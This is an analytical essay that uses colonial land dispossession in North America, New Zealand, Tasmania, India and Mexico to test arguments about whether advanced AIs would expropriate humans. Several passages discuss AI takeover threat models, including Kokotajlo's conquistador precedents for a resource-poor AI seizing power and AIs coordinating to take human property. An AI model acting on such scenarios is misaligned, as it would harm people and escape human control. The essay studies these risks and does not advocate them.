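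People also choose cases to suit their arguments. Those who argue that expropriation is ruinous cite Russia or Zimbabwe, while those who argue that it can be profitable cite the monasteries. Russia had the worst collapse of the six cases and the broadest taking, which fits the idea that fear grows when fewer owners can feel safe. But broad takings also remove more skilled owners, and Russia's coincided with a civil war. Six cases are far too few to separate these explanations.

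The English and German cases are the most relevant to a property law that protects only AIs, because many owners could tell that they were not the target. Neither case offers clear evidence that those owners feared for their own property. But the studies examined other questions, so this doesn't show that the owners felt safe. Still, if AIs studied this record before deciding whether to rob humans, they would find little reason to expect a general panic, provided they could clearly define whose property was protected and trusted one another to respect that rule.

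## North America: from buying Native land to taking it

Native nations once held all the land that is now the United States. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell et al., 2021) estimates that they have lost almost 99% of it. About two in five of the tribes studied have no recognised land. The 99% figure is rough because the records are patchy and tribal territories overlapped, but the true loss must be very high.

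Yet colonists, and later the United States, usually acquired this land through a kind of purchase. They signed deeds and treaties, paid something for most of the land, and for long periods rarely fought. The outcome was still close to what the jungle model predicts when the stronger party can use everything the weaker party owns.

### Furs and the first land purchases

Europeans who wanted furs needed Native people to catch the animals. *Indians on the Land*, by the historians White and Cronon, describes a trade in which Native hunters supplied beaver pelts, deerskins and bison robes for textiles, guns, alcohol and metal goods. Native buyers often cut up kettles to make arrowheads or jewellery. They also saw exchange as something like giving a wedding present, which leaves the other person with an obligation, so traders who wanted furs the next year had to be their friends or at least pretend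 to be.

The French, who mainly wanted furs, had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British, who mainly wanted farmland. The legal scholar Kades suggests in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that this was because Native people were by far the better trappers, so the French gained from working with them, whereas British farmers cleared the forests that Native hunters relied on. This fits the argument from comparative advantage. But the French also had too few colonists to take much land, about 70,000 around 1760, compared with well over a million British colonists.

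Richard White's history of the Great Lakes region, which Kades quotes, gives more weight to force. French, British and Native people accommodated one another there as long as neither side could get what it wanted by force. The accommodation ended when Native nations lost the power to insist on it.

The British also bought land. According to Historic Ipswich's *That we may avoid the least scruple of intrusion* (2025), the founders of Massachusetts told their colonists to buy the title of any Native people who claimed a right to the land. Under English law the king had already granted the land to the colony, so the colonists could legally have taken it without paying. Towns nevertheless insisted on voluntary sales and clear deeds, though the colonists did later take land.

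Conscience may have been one reason early colonists bought Native land, but they also had good reason to avoid a fight. In the war of 1675–76, Native forces destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its men died in the fighting.

The legal historian Stuart Banner examined how voluntary such sales were in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*. Carson (2006) and Foner describe two of his main points in their reviews of the book. First, Banner separates the right to govern land from the right to own it, so an English king could claim to rule a region while accepting that its inhabitants owned their fields. Second, he finds many signs that the English did accept this, including deeds, laws about purchases, and court cases that returned land to Native owners after settlers had seized it.

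Native people had property rights in colonial law, and courts sometimes enforced them, but many sales were still unfair. Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers* describes a busy market in which colonies freely licensed individuals to buy. Some buyers plied sellers with liquor, and others took advantage of confusion over who owned what. Squatters settled on land without buying it.

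In the Walking Purchase of 1737, Pennsylvania's rulers produced an old deed to as much land as a man could walk across in a day and a half, then hired fast runners to cover the distance. The Lenni Lenape lost far more land than they had expected, and in 1740 they petitioned colonial officials about what they called a "Great Wrong", according to the National Humanities Center.

### One lawful buyer

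Settlers could still bid against one another as long as private purchases were legal. Governments ended this competition through pre-emption, which gives a government the exclusive right to buy land from its indigenous owners. Many colonies had already passed such laws when Britain's Royal Proclamation of 1763 barred private purchases across British lands in North America. Congress did the same for the United States in the Trade and Intercourse Acts, beginning in 1790.

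The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Two land companies had bought land from the Illinois and Piankashaw peoples in 1773 and 1775. The United States later bought the same land from the same peoples, who were therefore paid twice, and sold part of it to William McIntosh. Heirs to the companies' claims sued him and lost. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Native people had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government.

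Kades explains the effect on prices using an example with two buyers and two tracts of land, each worth $3 an acre to settlers. If neither buyer bids against the other, each gets one tract for 2 cents an acre. If both bid high, each gets one tract for $1 an acre. If only one bids high, he gets both tracts. The table shows the buyers' profits, treating each tract as a single acre.

| | Second buyer bids low | Second buyer bids high |
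|---|---|---|
| First buyer bids low | $2.98, $2.98 | $0, $4 |
| First buyer bids high | $4, $0 | $2, $2 |

Each buyer does better to bid high whatever the other does, so both bid high and make $2 instead of $2.98. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the buyers, but it benefits the owners, who receive fifty times as much. If only the government may buy, it can offer 2 cents. These figures are loosely based on real ones. The United States typically paid tribes about 2 cents an acre or less, while charging settlers at least $2. It spent some of the difference on surveys, forts and negotiations, but still made a very large gain.

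In 1793 a group of Native leaders told American commissioners that they had never given the king or anyone else an exclusive right to buy their land, and that they considered themselves free to sell to anyone. Their objection made no difference, because Britain had promised not to buy and American courts would not recognise a private buyer's deed.

Pre-emption may also have protected Native owners from swindlers, and it reduced disputes over who had bought which land. But Kades points out that instead of buying the land itself, the government could have achieved both aims by auctioning it on the owners' behalf, deducting its expenses and giving them the rest.

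The right to be the only buyer of Native land was so valuable that governments traded it among themselves. In the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, the United States paid France about four cents an acre, mostly for a claim to rule the region and the exclusive right to buy its land. It still had to acquire the land itself from the people who lived there. As Lee (2017) observes in *Accounting for Conquest*, the purchase tripled the amount of land that the United States claimed but Native nations had not yet given up.

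### Bargaining with the only buyer

A tribe that owns the land is its only seller, so being the only buyer doesn't guarantee a low price. Kades models the negotiations as a game in which a peaceful sale gives the two sides gains of 10 to divide. Each side can bargain hard or give way, and if both bargain hard, they fight. Each cell lists the payoff to the United States first.

| | Tribe bargains hard | Tribe gives way |
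|---|---|---|
| United States bargains hard | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| United States gives way | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If the tribe expects the United States to bargain hard, it does better to give way and get 1 than to fight and get nothing. If the United States expects the tribe to bargain hard, it also does better to give way and get 3 instead of 2. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it will not back down.

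The United States usually made the more convincing threats, even when it was bluffing. In 1786 its negotiators told the Shawnees that refusing its terms would mean war and the destruction of their women and children. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, later admitted that the country had been in no condition to fight.

American negotiators also had much more practice. William Henry Harrison, a territorial governor and later president, negotiated 13 treaties between 1803 and 1815, whereas a chief might negotiate two or three in his life. In 1804 the Delaware and the Piankashaw both claimed an area of southern Indiana, and neither wanted to sell. Harrison first got the Delaware to agree. The Piankashaw, who feared they would end up with nothing, signed less than two weeks later. American negotiators also bribed chiefs secretly, so that the chiefs would not lose their influence.

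In a private letter to Harrison in February 1803, President Thomas Jefferson suggested using debt to obtain Native land. He wrote that the government should expand its trading posts and would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts there, because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to settle by giving up land. The posts could sell at cost, which would drive private traders out of business and leave Native customers with fewer other places to trade. Jefferson added that if any tribe was foolish enough to go to war, the United States should seize all its land and drive the tribe across the Mississippi.

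Selling land to pay a trading debt was less of an ordinary exchange when the creditor was the United States, which was also the only lawful buyer and had an army. In 1809, the Miami people asked William Henry Harrison, who was negotiating for the United States, for the price at which Americans sold land to one another. He replied with a veiled threat to "extinguish the council fire".

These negotiations support Wood's conclusion that military strength lowered treaty prices, but it is hard to say how much of the discount came from force. Tribes facing a strong army usually also faced a single buyer, and many had lost most of their people to disease. Isolating the effect of force would require comparing tribes that differed in military strength but were otherwise similar.

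The United States had good reason to prefer a cheap treaty to a war. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that the only thing to gain from an Indian war was land, which the country could buy for less. Native forces badly defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791, which supported his view. Kades therefore rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading. He argues that the government bought land where it could, bluffed or threatened where it had to, and fought when the rest failed. In 1830 the governor of Georgia similarly called treaties "expedients" for getting land from Native people without bloodshed.

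### Land that became less useful to its owners

The lowest price that an owner who is free to refuse will accept depends on what the land is worth to her. Suppose a forest is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the people who hunt in it. If settlers next door kill or scare away most of the deer, the forest may be worth only 10 to the hunters. The lowest price they will accept then falls from 40 to 10, even if nobody has threatened them.

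Kades argues that settlers at the edge of Native land repeatedly made it less valuable to its owners by cutting down trees, bringing in cattle and pigs, and hunting heavily. The government encouraged these settlers with cheap land, so each purchase could make the next one cheaper. Such sales are hard to classify as exchange or expropriation, because the owners may have been free to refuse, but the land they would have kept was worth much less than before.

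Disease did far more damage. White and Cronon put the Native population of North America at 10 to 12 million when Europeans arrived and below half a million by the early twentieth century. Other estimates of the original population are much lower or higher. Smallpox and other new diseases killed 90–95% of the people in some places. Epidemics lowered the price of Native land by reducing the number of people who could defend it and by leaving the survivors with more than they could use.

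Smallpox changed which Native nations were powerful. On the edge of the Great Plains, it hit crowded farming villages hardest in the 1780s and 1790s. The Sioux, then small and poor nomadic groups, suffered less and later came to dominate the region. Horses made buffalo easier to hunt, but the Sioux also gave up other sources of food. By the early 1880s the buffalo were almost gone, and the Sioux had little to fall back on. White observes that many Native peoples became dependent on outsiders without ever losing a war to them.

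The fur trade declined as well. Hunters wiped out the beaver in one region after another, and Europeans switched to silk hats. Native people then had less to sell apart from land. However, colonists had already been taking land along the Atlantic coast while the fur trade was still thriving further inland. The trade gave Europeans a reason to keep Native trappers alive and friendly only where there were still animals to trap.

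Native nations also lost their European allies. In the eighteenth century, a nation that disliked British terms could turn to France or Spain, which might offer guns, goods or soldiers. France gave up most of its North American territory in 1763. Britain stopped helping Native nations resist American expansion after the War of 1812, in which many of them had fought on its side, and Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819. This left Native nations to deal with the United States alone.

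### From treaties to battles

The shift from treaties to war came after most of these changes. According to Reason, the economists Anderson and McChesney found that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. In the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

Anderson and McChesney blame the shift from buying land to taking it on the standing army, which let settlers pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers. Anderson later tried to measure the army's effect. Birzer (2017) reports in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* that Anderson found a sudden increase of almost 11 battles a year with the Mexican War of 1846–48 and about 25 a year with the Civil War.

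These jumps are large, but the army was not the only thing that changed. Around the time of the Mexican War, the country expanded to the Pacific, and the California gold rush began in 1848. After the Civil War, railways crossed the Plains and hunters destroyed the buffalo. Measuring the army's effect by the jump at the date of each war includes the effects of all these other changes.

| Change | When it mattered most | Likely effect |
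|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | From first contact | Fewer defenders, lower land prices |
| Pre-emption | From 1763 | Lower land prices |
| Loss of European allies | 1763 to 1819 | Fewer guns, fewer places to turn |
| Decline of furs and game | Region by region, into the 1880s | Less need for Native labour, lower land prices |
| More settlers | US population 4 million in 1790, 17 million in 1840, 31 million in 1860 | Greater demand for land |
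| Larger army in the West | From 1846 | Settlers pay less of the cost of fighting |

The army's history does not fit the theory neatly either. The country had already accepted a standing army in the 1790s. Windisch (2018) argues that the terrible defeat of 1791 persuaded Americans that such an army might be the only way to save self-government. Treaties still outnumbered battles for another half-century.

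The army also shrank after the Civil War, just as battles became most frequent. Legends of America's *The Army In The Indian Wars, 1865-1890* describes strong opposition to a large standing army and a widespread belief that force was not needed to deal with Native nations. This objection is weaker because the army was still larger than before the war, and soldiers who had been fighting the South were now free to go west.

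The American Conservative offers some evidence of what officers wanted. It quotes General William Sherman, who wrote in 1866 that he did not see how the army could make "a decent excuse for an Indian war". This could mean that he wanted an excuse or that he saw no good reason to fight.

The same economic model seems to explain some wars that did not involve the US Army. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* (Benson 2006) uses it to explain fighting between Native nations. Some nations got horses and guns before others, which made fighting easier for them, and horses also made buffalo grounds more valuable. These changes had already led to war by the time the United States sent its army onto the Plains.

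The counts are also a weaker measure of coercion than they seem, because they include treaties signed under threat. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for deals that only the Senate could approve. Officials kept negotiating "agreements" after that, such as the one they brought to the Sioux in 1876.

The standing army probably made it easier for disputes in the West to turn into battles. But it cannot be the main reason Native nations lost their land, because most nations east of the Mississippi had lost theirs before 1846.

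### The removal of the Cherokees

According to Guive Assadi, Jefferson's policy was to persuade Native people to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest without harm. Assadi thinks this worked well for many tribes, including the Cherokees. By the 1820s the Cherokees had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. But they had become much less willing to sell. Improved land was worth more to them, and they made it a capital crime to sell tribal land without permission.

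Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land for cotton, and prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. In 1830 Congress narrowly passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the East. The act did not authorise him to force anyone to leave. Georgia meanwhile extended its own laws over the Cherokees and jailed missionaries who lived among them without a state licence.

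One of the missionaries, Samuel Worcester, took his case to the Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokees from the state. Kades suggests that the country may have approved of what Georgia was doing and in effect used the state as its agent.

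In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that sold all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The Cherokee government had not authorized them and protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote more than it needed. Soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees out in 1838, and thousands died in camps or on the journey west.

### Whether removal paid

Assadi argues that removal was both wrong and a bad deal for the United States. He attributes it to racist ideology and to the government's lack of police to keep settlers out. He says removal made other tribes much less willing to take American offers seriously, which worsened the costly wars that followed. If he is right, even a very strong government seriously harms itself when it breaks its promises to a weak people.

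The claim is plausible, but Assadi offers no evidence for it, and there are reasons to doubt the effect was large. Many Native people already distrusted the United States. The Shawnees had called Americans inevitably deceitful well before removal, and in the 1630s the Pequots had warned their neighbours that the English would eventually take their country. Tribes also signed more than a hundred treaties with the United States after 1838. Those that fought usually had more recent grievances. The Sioux, for example, went to war in 1876 after prospectors invaded land the United States had promised them only eight years earlier.

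Distrust does the stronger party little harm if the weaker party has no better option. A tribe might believe that the United States would break its next promise and still sign, because refusing would bring soldiers and settlers sooner. If distrust led tribes to demand a somewhat higher price, the government could afford it, since it was paying so little for land.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removal gave the United States 25 million acres and a profit of $1 an acre after all direct costs, but that distrust then doubled the price of the next 500 million acres from 2 cents to 4 cents an acre. The higher price would cost $10 million, leaving a profit of $15 million. Removal would be a mistake only if distrust also caused wars that cost more than $15 million. Assadi would therefore need to show that wars would have been much less frequent or less expensive if the Cherokees had kept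 their land.

He could make a stronger case from the direct costs. The Seminoles of Florida refused to leave. According to figures reproduced by Access Genealogy, the war to remove them employed 41,122 soldiers, about eight times as many as the northwestern war of 1790–95 and more than ten times as many as the operation against the Cherokees. The war cost $30 million or more by the usual estimates. The United States might well have saved money by leaving the Seminoles alone, as Washington's advice implied.

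Even if removal lost money for the country as a whole, it could still have been rational for the people who pushed for it. Planters and land speculators got cheap cotton land, and Georgia gave away Cherokee farms by lottery, while federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers. Anderson and McChesney's argument about who pays for war may therefore apply to removal, even though removal began more than a decade before the Mexican War.

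Removal did not frighten white landowners either. Sales of public land broke records in 1835 and 1836, while the government was driving several Native nations from the South. The buyers apparently did not see the government's treaty violations as a threat to their own federal deeds.

### Taking land by statute

By the 1880s most Native nations lived on reservations that the United States had promised them by treaty or order. Congress then divided up the reservations through the General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act. It gave each family its own plot, typically 160 acres, and let the government open the remaining land to settlers.

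Many of the act's supporters meant well. *The reformation of American Indian policy and the Flathead Confederation, 1877-1893* (Spehar, 1980) describes eastern philanthropists who feared that settlers would drive Native people to extinction and hoped to save them by making them citizens. But Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

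Much of this was "surplus" land that the government sold or gave to settlers. Native owners also lost many of their individual plots after receiving full title, the same kind white farmers had, because they could then sell or mortgage the land, and it could be seized for unpaid taxes.

The courts did not stop the taking of Native land. One treaty said the Kiowas and Comanches could lose no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men consented. The government failed to get enough valid signatures, and Congress opened the reservation anyway. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power to override the treaty.

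The government still risked losing some lawsuits, and settlers helped protect it against this. Allen and Leonard (2022) studied every homestead in sixteen western states and the land Native nations had given up there. Under the homestead laws, settlers could get public land nearly free by living on it and farming it. Most homesteading took place in the early twentieth century, after the fighting had ended. This timing conflicts with an earlier theory that homesteading was a cheap way to defend the frontier because the settlers would do the fighting.

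Allen and Leonard argue that the threat by then came from the courts. Once families had built farms on former treaty land, a tribe could not get the land back even if it later won its case. The Sioux won only money for the Black Hills in 1980, and they refused it because they wanted the land.

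## Other colonies, and what the colonial record implies for AI

In North America the colonisers mostly wanted land, and they took nearly all of it even though they usually recognised Native owners in law. Elsewhere, colonisers wanted cloth, silver or taxes, and some did not recognise local owners at all.

| | What the colonisers wanted | How costly resistance was | Local owners' standing in the colonisers' law | What local owners kept |
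|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Land, and at first food | High, with years of war | Full ownership from 1840 | About a tenth of the land by the 1910s |
| Tasmania | Pasture | High for a small colony, but brief | None | Almost nothing |
| British India | Trade goods, then taxes | Very high | Recognised, but heavily taxed | Most land, though many landlords lost theirs |
| Spanish Mexico | Silver, tribute and labour | High at first | Recognised, especially for allies and nobles | Much village land, but less as the population fell |

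### New Zealand

Early settlers in New Zealand depended on Māori for much of their food. Māori farmers grew wheat, ran flour mills and shipped produce to Auckland. They also outnumbered the settlers until the late 1850s.

In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), Britain recognised Māori ownership of their land and reserved the right of pre-emption for the Crown. Boast's *Te tango whenua* explains that the government treated Māori title as covering the whole country, even land that nobody farmed. Māori were therefore in a much stronger legal position than most colonised peoples.

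They still lost most of their land. According to Banner's *Conquest by Contract* (2000), they had over 60 million acres in 1800 and only 7 million by 1911, much of it poor farmland. Boast's figures, converted to acres, give a rough idea of how they lost most of the land.

| Period | Method | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–65 | Crown purchase | About 44 million (two-thirds of the country) |
| 1870–1928 | Crown purchase, North Island | About 10 million |
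| 1870–1928 | Private purchase | Perhaps 4 to 5 million |

The government also confiscated about 3.5 million acres from 1863 and later returned some of it, so confiscation accounts for at most about one-fifteenth of the land Māori had lost by 1911.

Banner asks how Māori could sell so much land and end up so poor. Some buyers lied, and some sellers wasted the money, but he argues that Māori would have done badly even if everyone had been honest and prudent. The colonial government set the rules of the market and kept changing them in ways that lowered the price.

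Pre-emption, for example, limited who could buy land. After Parliament abolished it in the 1860s, the new Native Land Court changed who could sell by turning land that tribes held in common into titles held by named individuals. At first the court put no more than ten names on a title, and those people became the legal owners even if they had only meant to represent the rest. From 1873 it listed every owner. Government agents could then buy up shares one at a time, have the court mark off the Crown's portion, and start buying shares in the remaining land.

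Suppose 100 people own a block of land worth £1,000, or £10 each, as long as it stays whole. If most of them sell, the rest will be left with awkward plots worth only £4 each. A buyer offers £5 a share. An owner who expects the others to hold out should refuse, but one who expects them to sell should accept. The buyer may therefore get the block for £500, whereas a chief selling for the whole tribe would have wanted at least £1,000.

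Māori also paid much of the cost of running the market. Boast reports that a survey alone could easily cost 20–25% of the value of a block, and owners also had to pay court fees and living costs in town while the court heard their case. Between 1890 and 1920 the government bought another 4.2 million acres for about £3.5 million, or roughly 17 shillings an acre. According to Thomson's *Buying the Land, Selling the Land by Richard Boast*, the payments would have given each Māori about £3 a year.

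The confiscations followed the invasion of the Waikato, a rich Māori farming district, in July 1863. By then the settlers outnumbered Māori and needed Māori wheat much less. The Spinoff's *Remembering raupatu* (2021) says Governor George Grey and his ministers had planned the confiscations before the invasion, and that by August they were recruiting soldiers with promises of seized land. The New Zealand Settlements Act, passed that December, let the government take land from tribes it considered rebels.

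New Zealand Wars' *Land Loss* puts the total confiscated at 3,490,737 acres, while University of Waikato's *Waikato Confiscation* gives 1.3 million hectares (about 3.2 million acres). The Waikato tribes lost almost all their land, and NZHistory notes that neutral and pro-government Māori lost land too. The historian Vincent O'Malley said in Waatea News' *Legacy of raupatu persists despite settlements* (2018) that the act followed laws once used against Irish Catholics, which made conquered people pay for their own conquest. A government that can pay its soldiers with the loser's land may think even an expensive war will cost it little.

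Donald McLean, the minister responsible for Māori affairs, concluded in 1869 that New Zealand's confiscations of Māori land had been an expensive mistake. That fits Guive Assadi's view that violent expropriation is often irrational. But changing the method did not protect Māori land, because the government went on to get far more of it through the Native Land Court and cheap purchases than it had by confiscation.

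The courts sometimes defied the government. When officials told the Native Land Court not to hear cases about confiscated land at Tauranga, it heard them anyway, and Parliament then passed a law to keep the court out of the district. An independent court could protect Māori owners only until the settlers' legislature changed the law.

### Tasmania

Unusually, Britain never recognised Aboriginal ownership of land in Tasmania or anywhere else in Australia. In 1768 the government had told the explorer James Cook to take possession of inhabited places only with the inhabitants' consent. But Cook and his naturalist, Joseph Banks, reported that Australia had few people, no farms, and nobody willing to trade. Banks also assured a government committee that the inhabitants could not stop 500 men from settling. The first governor's instructions, in 1787, were to land, secure his party against attack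 and start farming.

Publishers Weekly's review of Banner's later book, *Possessing the Pacific*, says he found that colonists' policies depended on how fast they settled, how well organised the local people were politically and, above all, whether those people farmed. Lorincz (2019) highlights another of his points, that a few people's early decisions could fix a land policy for centuries. Later Australian governments refused to buy Aboriginal land and cancelled private purchases of it. Until 1992, Australian courts held to the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody.

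In Tasmania, where the British settled in 1803, colonists wanted grassland for sheep. They had convicts to do the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. Fighting became intense in the 1820s. Historians' estimates vary, but it probably killed more than 200 colonists and several times as many Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent over 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but they captured only two. By the mid-1830s the government had moved around 200 survivors to Flinders Island, and by 1847 fewer than 50 of them were still alive there.

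Guive Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was clearly rational. Most historians would agree that the dispossession was almost complete, but several of his details are wrong or doubtful.

He says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with the last groups still fighting and persuaded them to stop. In 1846 people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with Robinson and the governor and kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that this amounted to a treaty, which the government broke. The governor later wrote that it had been a fatal error not to make a treaty at the start.

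Assadi also compares the Tasmanians to humans of half a million years ago. Archaeologists find that the Tasmanians gave up some tools over time, but whether they could no longer make fire is disputed, as he acknowledges. They certainly used fire skilfully, and their regular burning helped create the grasslands that attracted the colonists. Influenza, pneumonia and other diseases killed many people on Flinders Island, so the deaths there are less mysterious than he suggests. He describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, but thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today.

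The failed negotiation matters most for his argument. The two sides in Tasmania did reach an agreement, but the weaker side had no way to enforce it. If the Tasmanians had lost everything because nobody could make a deal with them, humans could take some comfort, because AIs will be able to talk to us.

### British India

The English East India Company was mainly a trader for its first century and a half in India. It bought cotton cloth and spices under permits from the Mughal emperors and other rulers, who were much stronger on land. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

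Trade continued, but the Company now used part of the taxes it collected from Bengalis to pay Bengali weavers for the cloth it shipped to London.

The Company wanted revenue and needed local people to farm the land and collect the rents. In 1793 it recognised Bengal's landlords as owners in return for a fixed yearly tax, set at about ten-elevenths of the rent they were supposed to collect. If they fell behind, it auctioned their estates. By one common estimate, estates owing about two-fifths of the land revenue had been auctioned by 1807. The buyers were mostly other Indians. Giving some Indians secure title could also harm others, since many peasants lost customary protections against their landlords.

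Assadi is right that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal families kept their lands until after independence. The ruling family of Hyderabad, which he mentions in the AXRP interview, ruled until India annexed the state in 1948, although it had handed several provinces over to the British. Fewer than 200,000 Britons lived among nearly 300 million Indians in 1900, so they would have found it very hard to run the country without its existing elites.

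India also provides some of the best evidence for the fear that Assadi's argument relies on. In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several Indian states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 they took over the large kingdom of Awadh. Many rulers and landlords who had lost territory, or expected to, joined the rebellion of 1857. After defeating it, Britain promised the remaining princes not to annex any more of their territory and gave most of Awadh's landlords their estates back.

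The rebellion had other causes, including soldiers' grievances, and many princes stayed loyal. Still, taking from some owners seems to have alarmed others, and the stronger party changed its policy. The alarmed owners had soldiers and could make the country very expensive to govern.

### Spanish Mexico

Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of a vast number of local allies. The Spanish wanted silver, tribute and labour. Cortés gave his followers the right to demand tribute and labour from particular towns, but not ownership of the towns' land.

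Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, which is true of some of them. Cortés granted the town of Tacuba to a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma, and descendants of one of Moctezuma's sons became Spanish counts. But Cortés hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor, in 1525.

Assadi also says, correctly, that Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, kept some of its lands. The Spanish Crown let Tlaxcala govern itself through its own council and never put it under a private Spanish overlord. Tlaxcala still owed the Crown a yearly tribute in maize, and Spanish ranchers gradually moved in. In 1591 the Crown gave further privileges, such as the right to carry arms and ride horses, to Tlaxcalans who agreed to settle the northern frontier.

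Other communities also kept land and defended it in Spanish courts, sometimes successfully. The Crown had a reason to hear their complaints, because villages that lost their fields to a conquistador could not pay tribute to the king. Like a ruler who suppresses lesser bandits, the Crown took from the villages itself but protected them from weaker takers.

Disease destroyed much of this protection. The population of central Mexico fell by roughly 90% in a century. Officials moved survivors into fewer towns, and Spaniards acquired much of the land left empty. People who kept their fields, and their legal right to them, could still be forced to leave and work in mines or on public projects.

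### Taking over a country and taking its property

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo describes three small Spanish and Portuguese forces that conquered huge regions in the early 1500s. He cites these conquests as evidence against the common view that an AI in a laboratory would need godlike technology to take over the world because it would start with hardly any resources.

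Cortés landed with about 500 men. For his last attack on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons and ships helped but were not good enough to explain their success. He suggests they also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience with unfamiliar peoples. They succeeded even while fighting one another. Cortés, for instance, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. If that is a guide, we should not count on rivalry between AIs to keep humans safe.

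In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey you. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next battle. He also has to be a better focal point than his rivals, so that people obey him because they expect others to. Assadi relies on the same mechanism to protect property. But if shared expectations can make thousands of people switch to a new ruler within two years, they may not protect an old property law very reliably.

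Some readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox hit the Aztecs in the middle of the war, and an epidemic had helped to start the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. One reader added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best answer is that disease did not help Albuquerque. However, Albuquerque wanted only a few ports, and he failed to take one of them, Aden, in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his competitors.

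Even if Kokotajlo is right that a small force can take over a country, it doesn't follow that the force will take everyone's property. He writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. That is true insofar as Spain claimed to rule over those allies, but it overstates what happened to Tlaxcala. A commenter on the talk points out that the Spanish at first governed through local elites and kept existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Aztec state fell in two years, but Mexican villages lost their land over centuries.

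Assadi could therefore accept much of what Kokotajlo says about conquest and still expect most owners to keep something.

### Whether partial expropriation is much better

In the interview, Assadi said that total expropriation and genocide were quite rare, even after conquests by technologically superior peoples. He gave the example of the Mongols, who considered killing the people of northern China and turning their farms into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. (Assadi attributes this to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü's life.)

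The story supports his claim that conquerors often leave people in place, but it is not very reassuring about AI. The farmers survived because their taxes were worth more than using their land as pasture, and Yelü would have had a harder time saving people who produced nothing.

Filan replied that countries often take some of another country's property, and that this must sometimes be in their interest. Assadi agreed, and even thought that Thomas Jefferson's plan to get most of the Native Americans' land through what he called "a semi-coerced sale" had been economically rational, though he did not say it was just. Filan also worried that one expropriation could lead to others, because property rights are hard to restore once broken.

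New Zealand shows how far partial takings can go without anyone deciding to take everything. In 1911, Māori still had roughly 12% of their land. Humans would be left with about the same share of their property if they lost a tenth of what remained in each of 20 disputes.

A small share might be enough if the economy grew quickly. McLean made a similar argument when buying land in the 1840s and 1850s, telling chiefs that British settlement would bring them economic benefits. Māori could have benefited if they had kept good land near the new towns, but many of the reserves they were supposed to keep were tiny or hard to reach. Te Ara's *Māori land loss in the North Island, 1860–1939* notes that Māori relied heavily on farming for goods to sell, so losing fertile land also hurt their trade. Similarly, humans who kept a tenth of everything could be very rich or very poor, depending on which assets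 they kept.

Assadi thinks conquerors take more when the gap in sophistication is larger. Tasmania and India fit this pattern, but the British also had different aims in the two places. They wanted land for sheep in Tasmania and taxes from India, and they could not have replaced India's population with settlers. Four cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

### How humans would differ from the colonised

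Humans would begin as the legal owners of almost everything. Assadi cites this as a major difference from Tasmania, where the two sides had never shared a system of property.

India is a better test than Tasmania of whether a shared legal system protects the weaker side. The East India Company first operated under Mughal law, got its trading privileges from Mughal rulers, and gained control of Bengal's taxes by accepting a Mughal office. The shared legal system did not prevent the takeover. It may have helped many landlords survive the takeover, because the Company found the existing system useful, but the Company then raised money by auctioning the estates of landlords who could not pay their taxes.

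Humans also control the legislatures, which Māori did not, and this favours humans for as long as it lasts. In 1863 few Māori men could vote, because voting depended on individual property and most Māori held land in common.

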